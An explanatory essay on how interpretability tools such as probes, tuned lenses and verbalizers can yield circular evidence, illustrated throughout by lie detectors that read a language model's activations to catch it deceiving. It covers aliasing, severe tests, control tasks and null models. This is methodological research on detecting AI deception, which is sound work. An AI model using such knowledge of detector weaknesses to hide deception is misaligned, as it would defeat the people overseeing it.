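# Circularity when interpretability tools are trained on the answers researchers expect

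## How interpretability tools get their training labels, and how a result can become circular

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers design the training procedure, but the procedure sets billions of numbers that nobody can understand just by looking at them. Researchers have built tools for reading the network's internal states, and many of those tools are themselves trained models. They learn from examples, and each example needs a right answer, called a label.

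Researchers often supply the training labels themselves, based on a theory of what the network has learned. The tool then learns to give the answers that the theory predicts. When researchers run the tool and get those answers, they may count them as evidence for the theory. Sometimes they are evidence, but the result is circular if the tool would have given the same answers had the theory been wrong.

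Several research groups are trying to build a lie detector for language models, a tool that would look at a model's internal states to detect when it "knows" that a statement is false. If a chatbot told a user that penguins can fly, the tool would have to tell whether the chatbot had never learned otherwise, was playing a part, or had been instructed to deceive.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an operation known as attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network (the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) reworks the vector at each position. Both add their results to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write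 the work of one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the vector once attention has added its share. An activation is the vector that the network computes at a given layer and token while processing an input. After the last layer, the model uses an output matrix to turn the final vector into a probability for every token that might come next.

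When the network under study, the target model, processes "Penguins can fly", its activation at the last word is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose looking for a model's beliefs in such activations. The usual ways of eliciting a person's beliefs, such as offering bets, do not work on a model because it cannot collect winnings. They compare finding beliefs in activations to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes a claim.

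The simplest tool for the job is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from an activation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant $b$, which gives the score $w \cdot h + b$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a set-up in which the target model is already trained, and the probe learns in a separate step from its own annotated dataset. The people who made that dataset supplied the labels. In the penguin case, the dataset would be a list of statements they had marked true or false.

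A researcher has to decide what to look for before training starts. According to *Beyond Decodability* (2026), researchers usually draw up hypotheses about what a model could plausibly encode, then try to extract each item from the activations. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that standard probing needs a separate probe for each proposition, which makes it a poor way to discover thoughts nobody had anticipated.

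True and false are also rather crude labels for what the target model knows, because it may be ignorant of the fact. People who build lie detectors deal with this by checking the model's own answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as what it consistently answers in its ordinary assistant role with no incentive to lie. The team samples five answers to each question, discards the questions the model gets wrong, and labels a reply as a lie if it contradicts the default belief. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes its labels from Liars' Bench, a collection of model transcripts in which a reply counts as a lie if someone instructed the model to deceive and it answered incorrectly on a statement it otherwise gets right. Such labels come partly from the target model and partly from the researchers' rule for interpreting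 its answers, and that rule already contains a view of what lying is.

To find out whether a probe has learned anything general, researchers hold back part of the data during training and test the probe on that part. A common measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a probe that detects false statements, AUROC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false statement a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0. The measure depends only on the order of the probe's scores, not their size.

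### Tuned lenses, verbalizers and explainer models

A tuned lens needs no human labels, because it is trained to match the target model's own final prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, built it to show how a model's prediction of the next token develops from layer to layer. The lens takes an activation from an intermediate layer and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each layer has its own learned translator, a matrix plus a constant vector, which converts the activation into the format used by the model's output matrix. Belrose and colleagues see the use of the model's predictions as labels as an advantage, because training on real-world labels can reward a translator for learning information that the model lacks.

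If a model is told to lie and then asked whether penguins can fly, a tuned lens might rank "no" above "yes" in the middle layers and "yes" above "no" at the end. A researcher could take this as a sign that the model knew the truth and then suppressed it. That interpretation was not part of the lens's training. The researcher adds it afterwards, when deciding what the early "no" means.

A verbalizer is a language model that takes in another model's activations, usually with a question, and outputs a description or answer in words. Barez and colleagues explain how Pan and colleagues trained one, LatentQA. The researchers give the target model a prompt designed to put it in a certain state, for example a request to convey "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", and store its activations. They then train the verbalizer to answer a question about how the assistant will respond. The expected answer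 is that it will sound self-assured. A commercial language model wrote the prompt, the question and the expected answer. The label is therefore a guess, based on the prompt's text, about what the activations contain.

For the lie detector, the prompt might tell the target model to insist that penguins fly, and the expected answer might be "The assistant knows this is false and is playing along." That answer is a sensible guess, but it could be wrong, and it would still be a guess if a researcher had written it by hand. Some methods don't need written answers. Patchscopes skips the training and pastes the activation into a prompt meant to make the target model describe it, though an unfamiliar vector in that position can garble the description. A natural language autoencoder pairs a verbalizer with a second model that must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's text.

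An explainer model is a language model trained to describe the target model's internal workings or the causes of its behaviour, for instance by stating that a certain phrase in the prompt influenced the answer. It is given a question about the target model, with or without activations. To get labels by measurement, researchers can delete the phrase, run the target model again, and record whether the answer changed. They can also use another language model's judgement of why the target model answered as it did, but the explainer then learns to reproduce that judgement.

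### When training on expected answers becomes circular

None of this training is circular in itself. People also calibrate ordinary instruments on known answers, as when they mark a thermometer's scale using ice water. A detector that has learned the expected answers can still fail on new cases, contrary to what the researchers expected. For example, Azaria and Mitchell trained the truth probes they published in 2023 on claims like "Penguins can fly" but not on negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly", and Herrmann and Levinstein found that the probes did not generalize to negations.

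Passing a test doesn't support a hypothesis if the detector would have passed even if the hypothesis were false. Whether it would have depends on the rival explanation of what the detector is reading. Suppose a probe is trained on statements about birds and passes a test on statements about cities. This is evidence against the explanation that it memorised facts about birds, but not against the explanation that it responds to odd-sounding sentences, because false statements about cities also tend to sound odd. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* uses a similar but harder test, scoring each lie detector on types of lie that were absent from its training.

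### Aliasing

Two hypotheses are aliased when they assign the same label to every training example. A probe can fit the labels equally well by computing either hypothesis, so which one it learns depends on other factors, such as which is easier to extract from the activations. Held-out examples from the same source are unlikely to distinguish the two, since they will usually agree there too.

A probe trained to detect truth may instead learn another property that coincides with truth in its training data. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a dataset of true and false statements has to stick to settled, unambiguous facts, and on such facts "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "accepted by the scientific community". More data of the same kind will not separate these properties, and many of the statements that could separate them are disputed, so nobody can label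 them with confidence. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) adds that a truth probe may be tracking how coherent or how likely a statement is.

The rule for labelling lies can also make the labels match a property other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reasonably drops the questions that the model gets wrong, because the team wants to test for knowledge the model demonstrably has. But on the remaining questions, the replies that contradict what the model believes are the same ones that are false, so a detector that tracked only falsehood would score just as well as one that tracked lying. Similarly, if every lie in a dataset follows an instruction to deceive and no honest reply does, a probe can pass by detecting the instruction.

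Even where the data do contain examples that separate two properties, AUROC can fail to show that a probe mixes them. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, has a short demonstration, which carries over easily to the lie detector. Let $T$ be 1 for false statements and 0 for true ones. Let $N$ be 1 for statements that sound odd and 0 for the rest. Compare two scores:

$$s_1 = T, \qquad s_2 = T + \alpha N \quad (0 < \alpha < 1)$$

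With $\alpha = 0.5$, $s_2$ gives 0.5 to "Bananas are berries", which is true but odd, and 1 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false but plausible. Every false statement scores at least 1 and every true one at most 0.5, so $s_2$ has an AUROC of 1, the same as $s_1$. But $s_2$ also changes when only the oddness of a statement changes, and a researcher can't detect this from AUROC alone.

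### Tool-supplied answers

Sometimes a correct-looking output comes from the tool's own capacity or knowledge rather than from the target model. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* points out that training a network to classify a camera's pictures does not mean the camera has learned to classify images. Similarly, if a model's activations preserve the whole input sentence, a sufficiently complex probe can find in them anything it could have found in the sentence itself. With enough examples, a large probe might learn that "penguins" and "fly" together mean "false", even if the target model had never made the connection.

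Verbalizers are more prone to circularity than probes. A probe starts with no knowledge of birds, whereas a verbalizer is a language model that was probably trained on plenty of text about penguins. It may reconstruct the input text from the activations, a shortcut known as text inversion, and then answer from that text. If so, the answer "The model knows that penguins cannot fly" is evidence about the verbalizer rather than the target model. Researchers typically start a verbalizer from a copy of the target model, which makes the source of an answer even harder to identify because the two share most of what they learned.

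The tuned lens has a milder form of the problem. Its training does not reward it for adding facts that the target model lacks, but a translator at an early layer may learn to predict what later layers will compute. The lens would then display a prediction that the model had not yet computed at that layer.

### A shared judge

Circularity can also enter through grading, when the source that wrote the training labels, or a model of the same kind, grades the tool's output. In the earlier verbalizer example, the language model that wrote the expected answer, "The assistant knows this is false and is playing along," might also grade the verbalizer's answers to new prompts. If it wrongly treats role-playing models as always keeping track of the truth, the same error affects both the training labels and the grades. The verbalizer learns the error and gets high grades for repeating it. Testing on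 new prompts won't expose the error as long as the same judge decides which answers are right. A team of people can cause the same problem if they use one fixed rule for what counts as a lie in both labeling and grading.

The overlap can be less obvious. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, compares lie detectors on models with hidden beliefs, and verifies those beliefs in each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One of the detectors is a judge that also reads the chain of thought. Cooney acknowledges that verifying beliefs this way partly favours the judge, because it selects for beliefs that appear in written reasoning.

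### Decodable, represented, used

A lie detector could avoid all of these traps and still not show that a model "knows" anything. Falsehood is decodable from an activation if some function of the activation predicts it on new statements. *Beyond Decodability* cautions that a high decoding score shows only that the information is available. The kind of function also matters. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) give the example of the retina. Its output contains the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process the signal much further before a simple linear readout could recover it. They regard linear decoding as a test of whether information is in a usable format. This is a stricter test than whether the information is present, but it does not establish that anything downstream uses the information.

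The claim that the model represents the falsehood means that some internal state stands for it. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation, which makes the claim nearly empty. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* takes a stricter notion from the philosophy of cognitive science. On this notion, activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the system uses that information to perform its task, and they could in principle misrepresent it.

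The last condition means that a truth probe can be marked wrong when it reads the model's belief correctly. Suppose the target model wrongly takes "Bananas are berries" to be false. An activation that represents this belief should fall on the "false" side, but the statement is labeled true because the label comes from botany.

A model uses information if the information affects what the model does next. Probing alone cannot establish this. Belinkov observes that once the researcher has stored the activations, the original model's task plays no further part, and the probe's score reflects only a correlation between activations and labels. The information might be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. Herrmann and Levinstein list use as one of four requirements for a belief-like representation, along with accuracy, coherence (consistent verdicts on logically related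 sentences) and uniformity (one way of reading the representation across all subjects).

These accounts disagree about what counts as representation. Harding includes use in the definition, while Baker and colleagues treat information, usability and use as levels that suit different research projects, and deny that the later levels are more correct. Which definition we choose probably matters little for the lie detector, because "the model knew and said otherwise" describes a state that affects what the model does, and even a high AUROC measures only decodability.

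## When a tool's success counts as evidence for the hypothesis behind its labels

Suppose a lie detector scores well on statements it has never seen. Let H be the hypothesis that its probe reads whether the target model takes a statement to be false, and let K be the rival hypothesis that the probe responds to odd-sounding sentences. The result R, a high score, supports H over K only to the extent that R was more probable under H. Bayes' rule expresses this as a multiplication:

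$$\frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(K \mid R)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(K)} \times \frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(R \mid K)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, meaning how much more probable the researcher thought H was than K before seeing the result. The second is the likelihood ratio.

A researcher considers only H and K and initially thinks them equally likely. Nearly all the false statements in the test set sound odd, so a high score has probability 0.95 under H and 0.90 under K. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and a high score raises belief in H from 0.50 to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 0.51. If the researcher instead uses a test set in which half of the false statements sound plausible and half of the true ones sound odd, the probability of a high score under K may be much lower. If it falls to 0.05 under K and stays at 0.95 under H, a high score raises belief in H from 0.50 to 0.95/(0.95 +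 0.05) = 0.95.

Repeating the weak test does not help much. Even if ten such test sets were independent, ten high scores would give a ratio of about 1.7 and a belief of 0.63. The sets are not independent, because a probe that passed the first by detecting odd sentences will very probably pass the other nine the same way.

The strong test is also limited, because it gives evidence only against the rival it was built for. A third hypothesis is that the probe detects whether scientists accept a statement. Scientists accept "Bananas are berries" however odd it sounds, so the high score also has a probability of 0.95 under this hypothesis. If each of the three hypotheses has a prior of one third, H and the new rival both end at 0.49.

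These probabilities are made up, and in practice P(R | H) is hard to estimate. P(R | K) is often easier, since a researcher can construct a case where K is true and run the same analysis on it. Here, the researcher could train a classifier only on how odd each sentence sounds and check whether it passes.

### Using the same data twice

Philosophers of science have long argued about the related question of whether data used to build a theory can also support it. In the traditional terms, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a prediction is a consequence of a theory that nobody had verified when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation is one that somebody had already verified. Predictivists hold that predictions confirm a theory more strongly than accommodations do.

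*Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) argues that evidence can support a theory whether it was discovered before or after the theory was proposed. Astronomers already knew the details of Mercury's orbit when Einstein proposed general relativity, but those details support the theory because they played no part in its construction. By contrast, a creationist following Gosse might say that God made the world in 4004 BC with fossil-like patterns already in the rocks. This theory entails the fossil record only because the creationist already knew the record and built it into the theory. The obvious rule is that evidence cannot support a theory if someone used it to construct the version of the theory that entails it. Philosophers call this the "no double use" or use-novelty rule.

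As it stands the rule is too strict. Worrall's example is a physicist who already accepts that light is a wave and wants the wavelength of sodium light. The physicist shines the light through two slits a distance $d$ apart onto a screen at distance $D$, measures the distance $X$ from the central bright fringe to the next one, and calculates

$$\lambda = \frac{dX}{\sqrt{X^2 + D^2}}$$

The fringe measurement produces the hypothesis about the wavelength and is also excellent evidence for it. Worrall explains this by distinguishing support for a specific version of a theory from support for the theory itself. The fringes support a specific wavelength for someone who already has good reason to accept the wave theory. Likewise, the fossils give a convinced creationist reason to accept the version in which God made the rocks with those patterns in them, but they don't support the belief that God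 made the world in 4004 BC.

If the target model has a direction in its activations that represents falsehood, training a probe on labeled statements is a sensible way to find it. The probe is much less useful as evidence that the model has such a direction, because training would have picked out some direction even if it didn't.

### Severe tests

Mayo (2014), in *Some surprising facts about (the problem of) surprising facts*, replaces the ban on double use with a requirement on the test. Data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and such a good fit would have been very improbable if the hypothesis were false. Mayo calls a test that meets this requirement severe.

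Mayo's favourite case of legitimately reusing data involves a dent in a 1976 Camaro. After the accident, Mayo searched nearby for a car whose tail fin matched the dent. The police then had the driver come back and reverse into the Camaro again. The fin fitted perfectly and had silver paint chips on it. Using the dent both to find the suspect and as evidence against him breaks the use-novelty rule, which says that data used to arrive at a hypothesis can't also support it. But the evidence was still good, because a car that hadn't made the dent would have been very unlikely to fit it so well.

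Velikovsky, who believed that ancient peoples had lived through cosmic cataclysms, is at the other extreme. When a culture's records didn't mention these events, he attributed the omission to collective amnesia. He could give the same explanation for any culture whose records left them out, whether or not it had forgotten anything. Searching for correlations is an intermediate case. Someone who tests 20 unrelated factors at the usual 5 per cent threshold will find at least one "significant" correlation about 64 per cent of the time, so any assessment of the result has to take the search into account.

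Hitchcock and Sober objected that requiring severity would rule out ordinary measurement, because a ruler always yields some length that fits the reading. Mayo (2008), in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, replies that they confuse two questions. A good ruler is certain to give some answer, but it is very unlikely to give a false one. Similarly, the fact that a verbalizer produces a description of any activation is not a flaw in itself. It would be a flaw if the verbalizer were just as likely to output "the model knows this is false" when the model does not know.

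Use-novelty isn't sufficient either, and this matters more for interpretability. Held-out statements played no part in training, so they are use-novel. But they usually cannot separate aliased hypotheses, because the researchers labeled them using the same idea they used to label the training statements.

Severity also requires more than a good likelihood ratio against one rival, because for Mayo "H is false" has to cover every way H could be false. The 1919 eclipse measurements of starlight bending near the sun fitted Einstein's prediction better than Newton's, but they severely tested only general relativity's prediction about the bending of light, not the whole theory.

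Statisticians disagree about whether severity should have any place in inference. Mayo (2025) addresses critics who reject it because of the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in a dataset lies in how probable each hypothesis makes the observed data. If a researcher keeps adding test statements until a probe's accuracy differs "significantly" from guessing, the result is worthless by Mayo's standard, because the procedure would eventually succeed even with a useless probe, but under the likelihood principle the reason for stopping is irrelevant. In *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022) fault Mayo's account for neglecting how specific a hypothesis's predictions are, and offer a Bayesian version of severity. On any of these views, the first lie-detector test counts for very little, because its result is almost as probable under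 K as under H.

In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) turns the idea into a statistical test. The researcher names one outcome that the algorithm should predict and one that it should not, such as race for a university admissions tool. The algorithm passes only if its average error, after recalibration for each outcome, is reliably lower on the intended one. In the admissions example, the algorithm passed with respect to gender but not race. Failing is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference. A lie-detector team could run the same comparison between falsehood and oddness. Passing would mean only that the probe predicts falsehood better than oddness, so it might still respond to oddness.

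### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists met a version of this problem in brain imaging. An fMRI scanner measures activity in up to about 100,000 small volumes of the brain, called voxels, and researchers usually choose some of them for closer analysis. If they use the same data to choose the voxels and to test their hypothesis, the choice can bias the test. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) calls this double use of the data "double dipping".

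The main demonstration used scans of people looking at pictures of objects and judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The team first used all the scans to select voxels that responded differently between conditions, then split the scans, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. The team then ran the same analysis on random numbers and got equivalent results. When they chose the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance, and so did accuracy on the task. Accuracy on the type of object stayed at about 75 per cent, so that effect was real, although the first analysis had exaggerated it.

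Of 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis of this kind, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all these papers were wrong, since the distorted analysis might not be central to a paper, or the distortion might be small.

The analogy with interpretability holds when a researcher tries a probe on every layer and reports the best test score. Choosing the layer on separate data fixes that problem, but independent data don't fix aliasing, because falsehood and oddness coincide systematically, not by chance.

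*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) separates circular analyses of noise, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues described, from circular analyses of knowledge. In the latter, a researcher tests a new idea against a null hypothesis so weak that the idea is almost bound to beat it. Rubinov's joke example is "cosmicity", the resemblance of a system to the universe. Brains score highly because, like the universe, they consist of billions of interacting elements spread through space. A comparison that leaves out the known structure of neural circuits will make cosmicity look like a discovery, and the result will replicate. Rubinov estimates that circular analyses of knowledge affected more than three thousand studies in network neuroscience over a decade. The remedy is to compare the new idea with a benchmark that already includes everything important that is known.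 For a lie detector, that would mean comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only the oddness of the sentences, instead of with the chance level of 0.5.

Even so, the brain-imaging researchers knew which picture and task each subject had, because they had assigned them. Lie-detector researchers often lack this knowledge because they have to infer what a model believes. If the resulting label is wrong, neither new data nor a better benchmark will correct it.

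### What makes an explanation the only one that fits

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from another brain-imaging study. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis picked out "active" voxels. The paper opens with a similar result for language models, in which a probe detects sentiment in a model with random weights, and then sets out a general framework for interpretability claims.

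In this framework an interpretability task has three ingredients. There is a set of questions about the network, with a distribution $\mu$ giving the weight of each. There is a class $\mathcal{E}$ of admissible explanations, such as linear probes or circuits (subnetworks said to carry out a behaviour). And there is an error measure $D$. If $\mathfrak{C}$ is the network together with its inputs, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ the true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ gives, then the explanation's average error is

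$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error. The paper distinguishes four ways in which this can go wrong:

- Estimation error: the result changes with the random seed, the dataset or the settings, or the researcher has tried many comparisons without correcting for them.
- Misspecification: even the best admissible explanation fits badly, as when a researcher allows only linear probes and the network stores the property in a nonlinear form.
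- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher shows that a probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes it.

A task is identifiable when exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest average error, apart from differences the researcher chose in advance to ignore. Even a simple task can fail this condition. Suppose an input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. The researcher wants to know which nodes produce the output, and tests each candidate circuit by setting the nodes outside it to 0. The circuit with only $A$, the circuit with only $B$, and the circuit with both all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, and no rule that treats them alike can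 break it, because swapping them changes nothing in the network.

Asking more questions can break the tie. Suppose the researcher also asks what happens when $A$ is forced to 1. The real network then outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit containing only $B$ still predicts an output equal to $X$, which is wrong when $X$ is 0. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the circuit containing only $A$ in the same way, leaving the circuit with both nodes as the single best explanation. When some explanation fits perfectly, adding questions can rule out perfect explanations but never create new ones.

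The framework fits supervised probes less well than circuits because it assumes that the right answers come from the network. A truth probe's right answers come from the researcher's labels, so a low error means agreement with those labels. Identifiability does not settle what the probe reads either. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has exactly one best solution for a given dataset, but "it reads falsehood" and "it reads oddness" can both describe that solution. In the paper's terms, the problem is then a mismatch between measurement and claim. The paper also concedes that the framework lets researchers choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, provided they report the choice.

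### Who might reject these demands

One objection to the paper is that interpretability needs better methods, not more statistics. The paper replies that many of the better methods, such as probes with limited capacity and comparisons with random baselines, are already statistical remedies. A realist may object that a network implements one particular algorithm and the job is to find it. The paper does not dispute this, but notes that finding the algorithm requires evidence that singles it out, which is what identifiability means. Others would choose the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. That can help, but it does not settle the case of the two copied nodes. Some statisticians would treat explanations as descriptive summaries of a function and leave out causation. This works for claims about correlation, but not for the claim that a component carries out a step.

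The pragmatic view is that users of a lie detector needn't care what it reads if it catches lies. This view is harder to answer, because the paper shares much of it. The paper replies that a test of usefulness can also produce dead salmons if it has no null model and no estimate of uncertainty. What the detector reads also matters because the right action can depend on the interpretation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a translation model and a dataset in which every doctor is male and every male is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine Spanish article could be detecting doctors or men, and the dataset can't show which. If it detects doctors, the model is biased and someone should fix it, but if it detects men, the neuron is no sign of bias.

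A pragmatist could accept all this and test the tool on more varied cases. For the lie detector, those would include plausible-sounding lies, and someone who cared only about whether H is true would run the same test. The two positions differ on lies that nobody can collect in advance, such as those of a future model that is better at deception. For those lies, the detector's past usefulness is reassuring only if it worked for a reason that will still hold.

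The paper exempts exploratory work because its purpose is to generate hypotheses, not to test them. This seems right, since nobody should need a null model before looking through activations for something interesting, but the boundary is vague. Rubin (2025) notes that neither statistical theory nor the philosophy of science has an agreed formal definition of the difference between exploratory and confirmatory analysis. Mayo's Camaro example suggests judging the claim instead of the label on the study. A direction that someone stumbled on while browsing activations is at first only a lead, even if it was published as a finding. It can become well supported if it later passes a test that it would probably have failed had it been tracking oddness.

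## Shuffled labels and randomised networks

A probe can score well without detecting anything the target model has learned. The probe may have enough capacity to learn the task itself, or the score may be due to chance. One way to check is to repeat the experiment with random labels, or on a network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well, the original score is weak evidence about the target model.

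### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tried this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on the words around it. Their probe took the vector for one word and predicted which of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, the word had. The correct tags came from text that linguists had annotated.

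Their control task keeps the sentences, the vectors and the 45 tags, and changes only which tag counts as correct:

1. Draw one random tag for each distinct word in the vocabulary, choosing common tags more often than rare ones, as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "penguin" draws "adverb", it is an adverb everywhere.
3. Train a new probe of the same kind on these labels and test it on held-out sentences.
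4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags. Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity.

When each word is assigned a tag at random, grammatical information doesn't help a probe predict the tags. The probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorise its tag.

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was 0.1 points better at predicting real tags and 21.6 points better at memorising random ones, so its small advantage on the real task may not reflect anything about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time,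 did not help on this task. Researchers still use the method, although ELMo is long obsolete.

The random labels have to follow a rule, which here is one tag per word. If Hewitt and Liang had drawn a new tag for every occurrence, the probe could have learned nothing that applied to held-out sentences, and even a huge probe would have scored at chance. A lie-detector team could draw one random label per subject, so that every statement about penguins counts as true and every statement about Sydney as false, and then test the probe on new statements about the same subjects. If the probe does well, it can memorise subjects, and it might have done so with the real labels too.

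### The objections of Pimentel and colleagues

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, think the distinction between a probe that extracts information and a probe that learns the task is a mistake. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much knowing the vector $R$ reduces uncertainty about the tag $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

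$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag before seeing the vector, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. An imperfect probe overestimates $H(T \mid R)$, so it underestimates the information the vector carries about the tag. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so on this view researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however large it is.

They then prove that if no two sentences produce the same vectors, a network's vectors hold exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, which is awkward for probing as a whole. Let $T$ be the tags, $S$ the sentence and $R(S)$ the vectors that the network computes from it. Processing can lose information about the tags but never add any, so $I(T;S) \ge I(T;R(S))$. Because each sentence has different vectors, someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. Recovering it is also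 processing, so $I(T;R(S)) \ge I(T;S)$, and the two quantities are equal.

The proof applies to truth as well as grammar. A target model's activations for "Penguins can fly" carry exactly as much information about whether the statement is true as the words themselves. So do the activations of a network with random weights, as long as different sentences still give different vectors. A perfect probe would therefore get the same result from both networks.

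The proof applies to perfect probes, but real probes learn from limited data, and some vectors make a label much easier to learn than others do. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that researchers rigorously define ease of extraction, though they don't attempt a definition themselves. A finding about truth in activations can therefore be a discovery only if it shows that the information is in a convenient format, not just that it is present. Baker and colleagues draw much the same distinction between information and usability.

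Pimentel and colleagues also object to how Hewitt and Liang build their control tasks. In English, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. That makes the control a rather odd comparison, because a lookup table can solve it without any learned weights. The table returns the tag that a word had in the training data, or the most common tag if the word is new. If 3 per cent of the test words are new and the most common tag is correct for 15 per cent of those, the table is wrong on 0.03 × 0.85 of the words, so its accuracy is about 97.5 per cent.

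They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, since people have to memorise words to know a language. This is a fair point about language, but it has less force for a lie detector, where the researcher wants to rule out a probe that memorised which subjects go with false statements.

The two teams interpret the same errors differently. The larger probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the annotators had marked it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe found signs of a plural and signs of a name separately and combined them itself. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the larger probe is more accurate overall, so it misleads the researcher less often.

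Pimentel and colleagues propose comparing the network's vectors with a simpler source of information. They tested BERT, a language model from Google, against fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context. BERT gave a higher estimate of information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages, and never by more than 9 per cent. For grammatical relations between words, its largest advantage was 12 per cent, in English. Some of the part-of-speech estimates were lower for BERT than for fastText, which the theory rules out, and they attribute this to limited training data. Even a carefully chosen large probe therefore doesn't measure the quantity in the theorem.

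### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks so that only the probe could learn them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, checked this by running a control task on two copies of the language model GPT-2, one trained and one with random weights. They compared a linear probe, a probe with hidden layers, and a method of their own with no separate classifier. In that method they put learned vectors in front of the text and have GPT-2 itself output the tag. All figures are percentages:

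| Tool | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Control tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Learned prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Control accuracy fell for all three tools when the network was random. It should have stayed the same if it measured only the tool's capacity. It probably fell because a probe can't memorise the tag for "penguin" unless it can recognise "penguin" in the activation, and some activations make that easier than others.

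The two controls also disagree about the learned prompt, so a team that ran only one could have defended opposite conclusions depending on which it chose. The prompt is the worst of the three by selectivity, but it looks like the best on the random network because it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.58.

Hewitt and Liang's own results had already suggested this. The same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer (31.4) than on its first (26.0), and they suggested that the second layer makes words harder to identify. When they randomised the part of ELMo that mixes in context but kept its trained vectors for individual words, control accuracy rose from 71.2 to 75.7. Li and colleagues reset everything, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two results. A description of a random-network control is therefore incomplete unless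 it says which parts were randomised.

### Null models and a test that uses them

A null model is a version of the network or data that is known to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher runs the whole analysis on it and sees what comes out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds, which remove different things:

- Random weights keep the architecture and remove everything the network learned.
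- Reinitialising some blocks removes only what those layers learned.
- A random rotation of the activations keeps the distances and angles between them but changes which number holds what.
- A checkpoint from partway through training has learned some things and not others.
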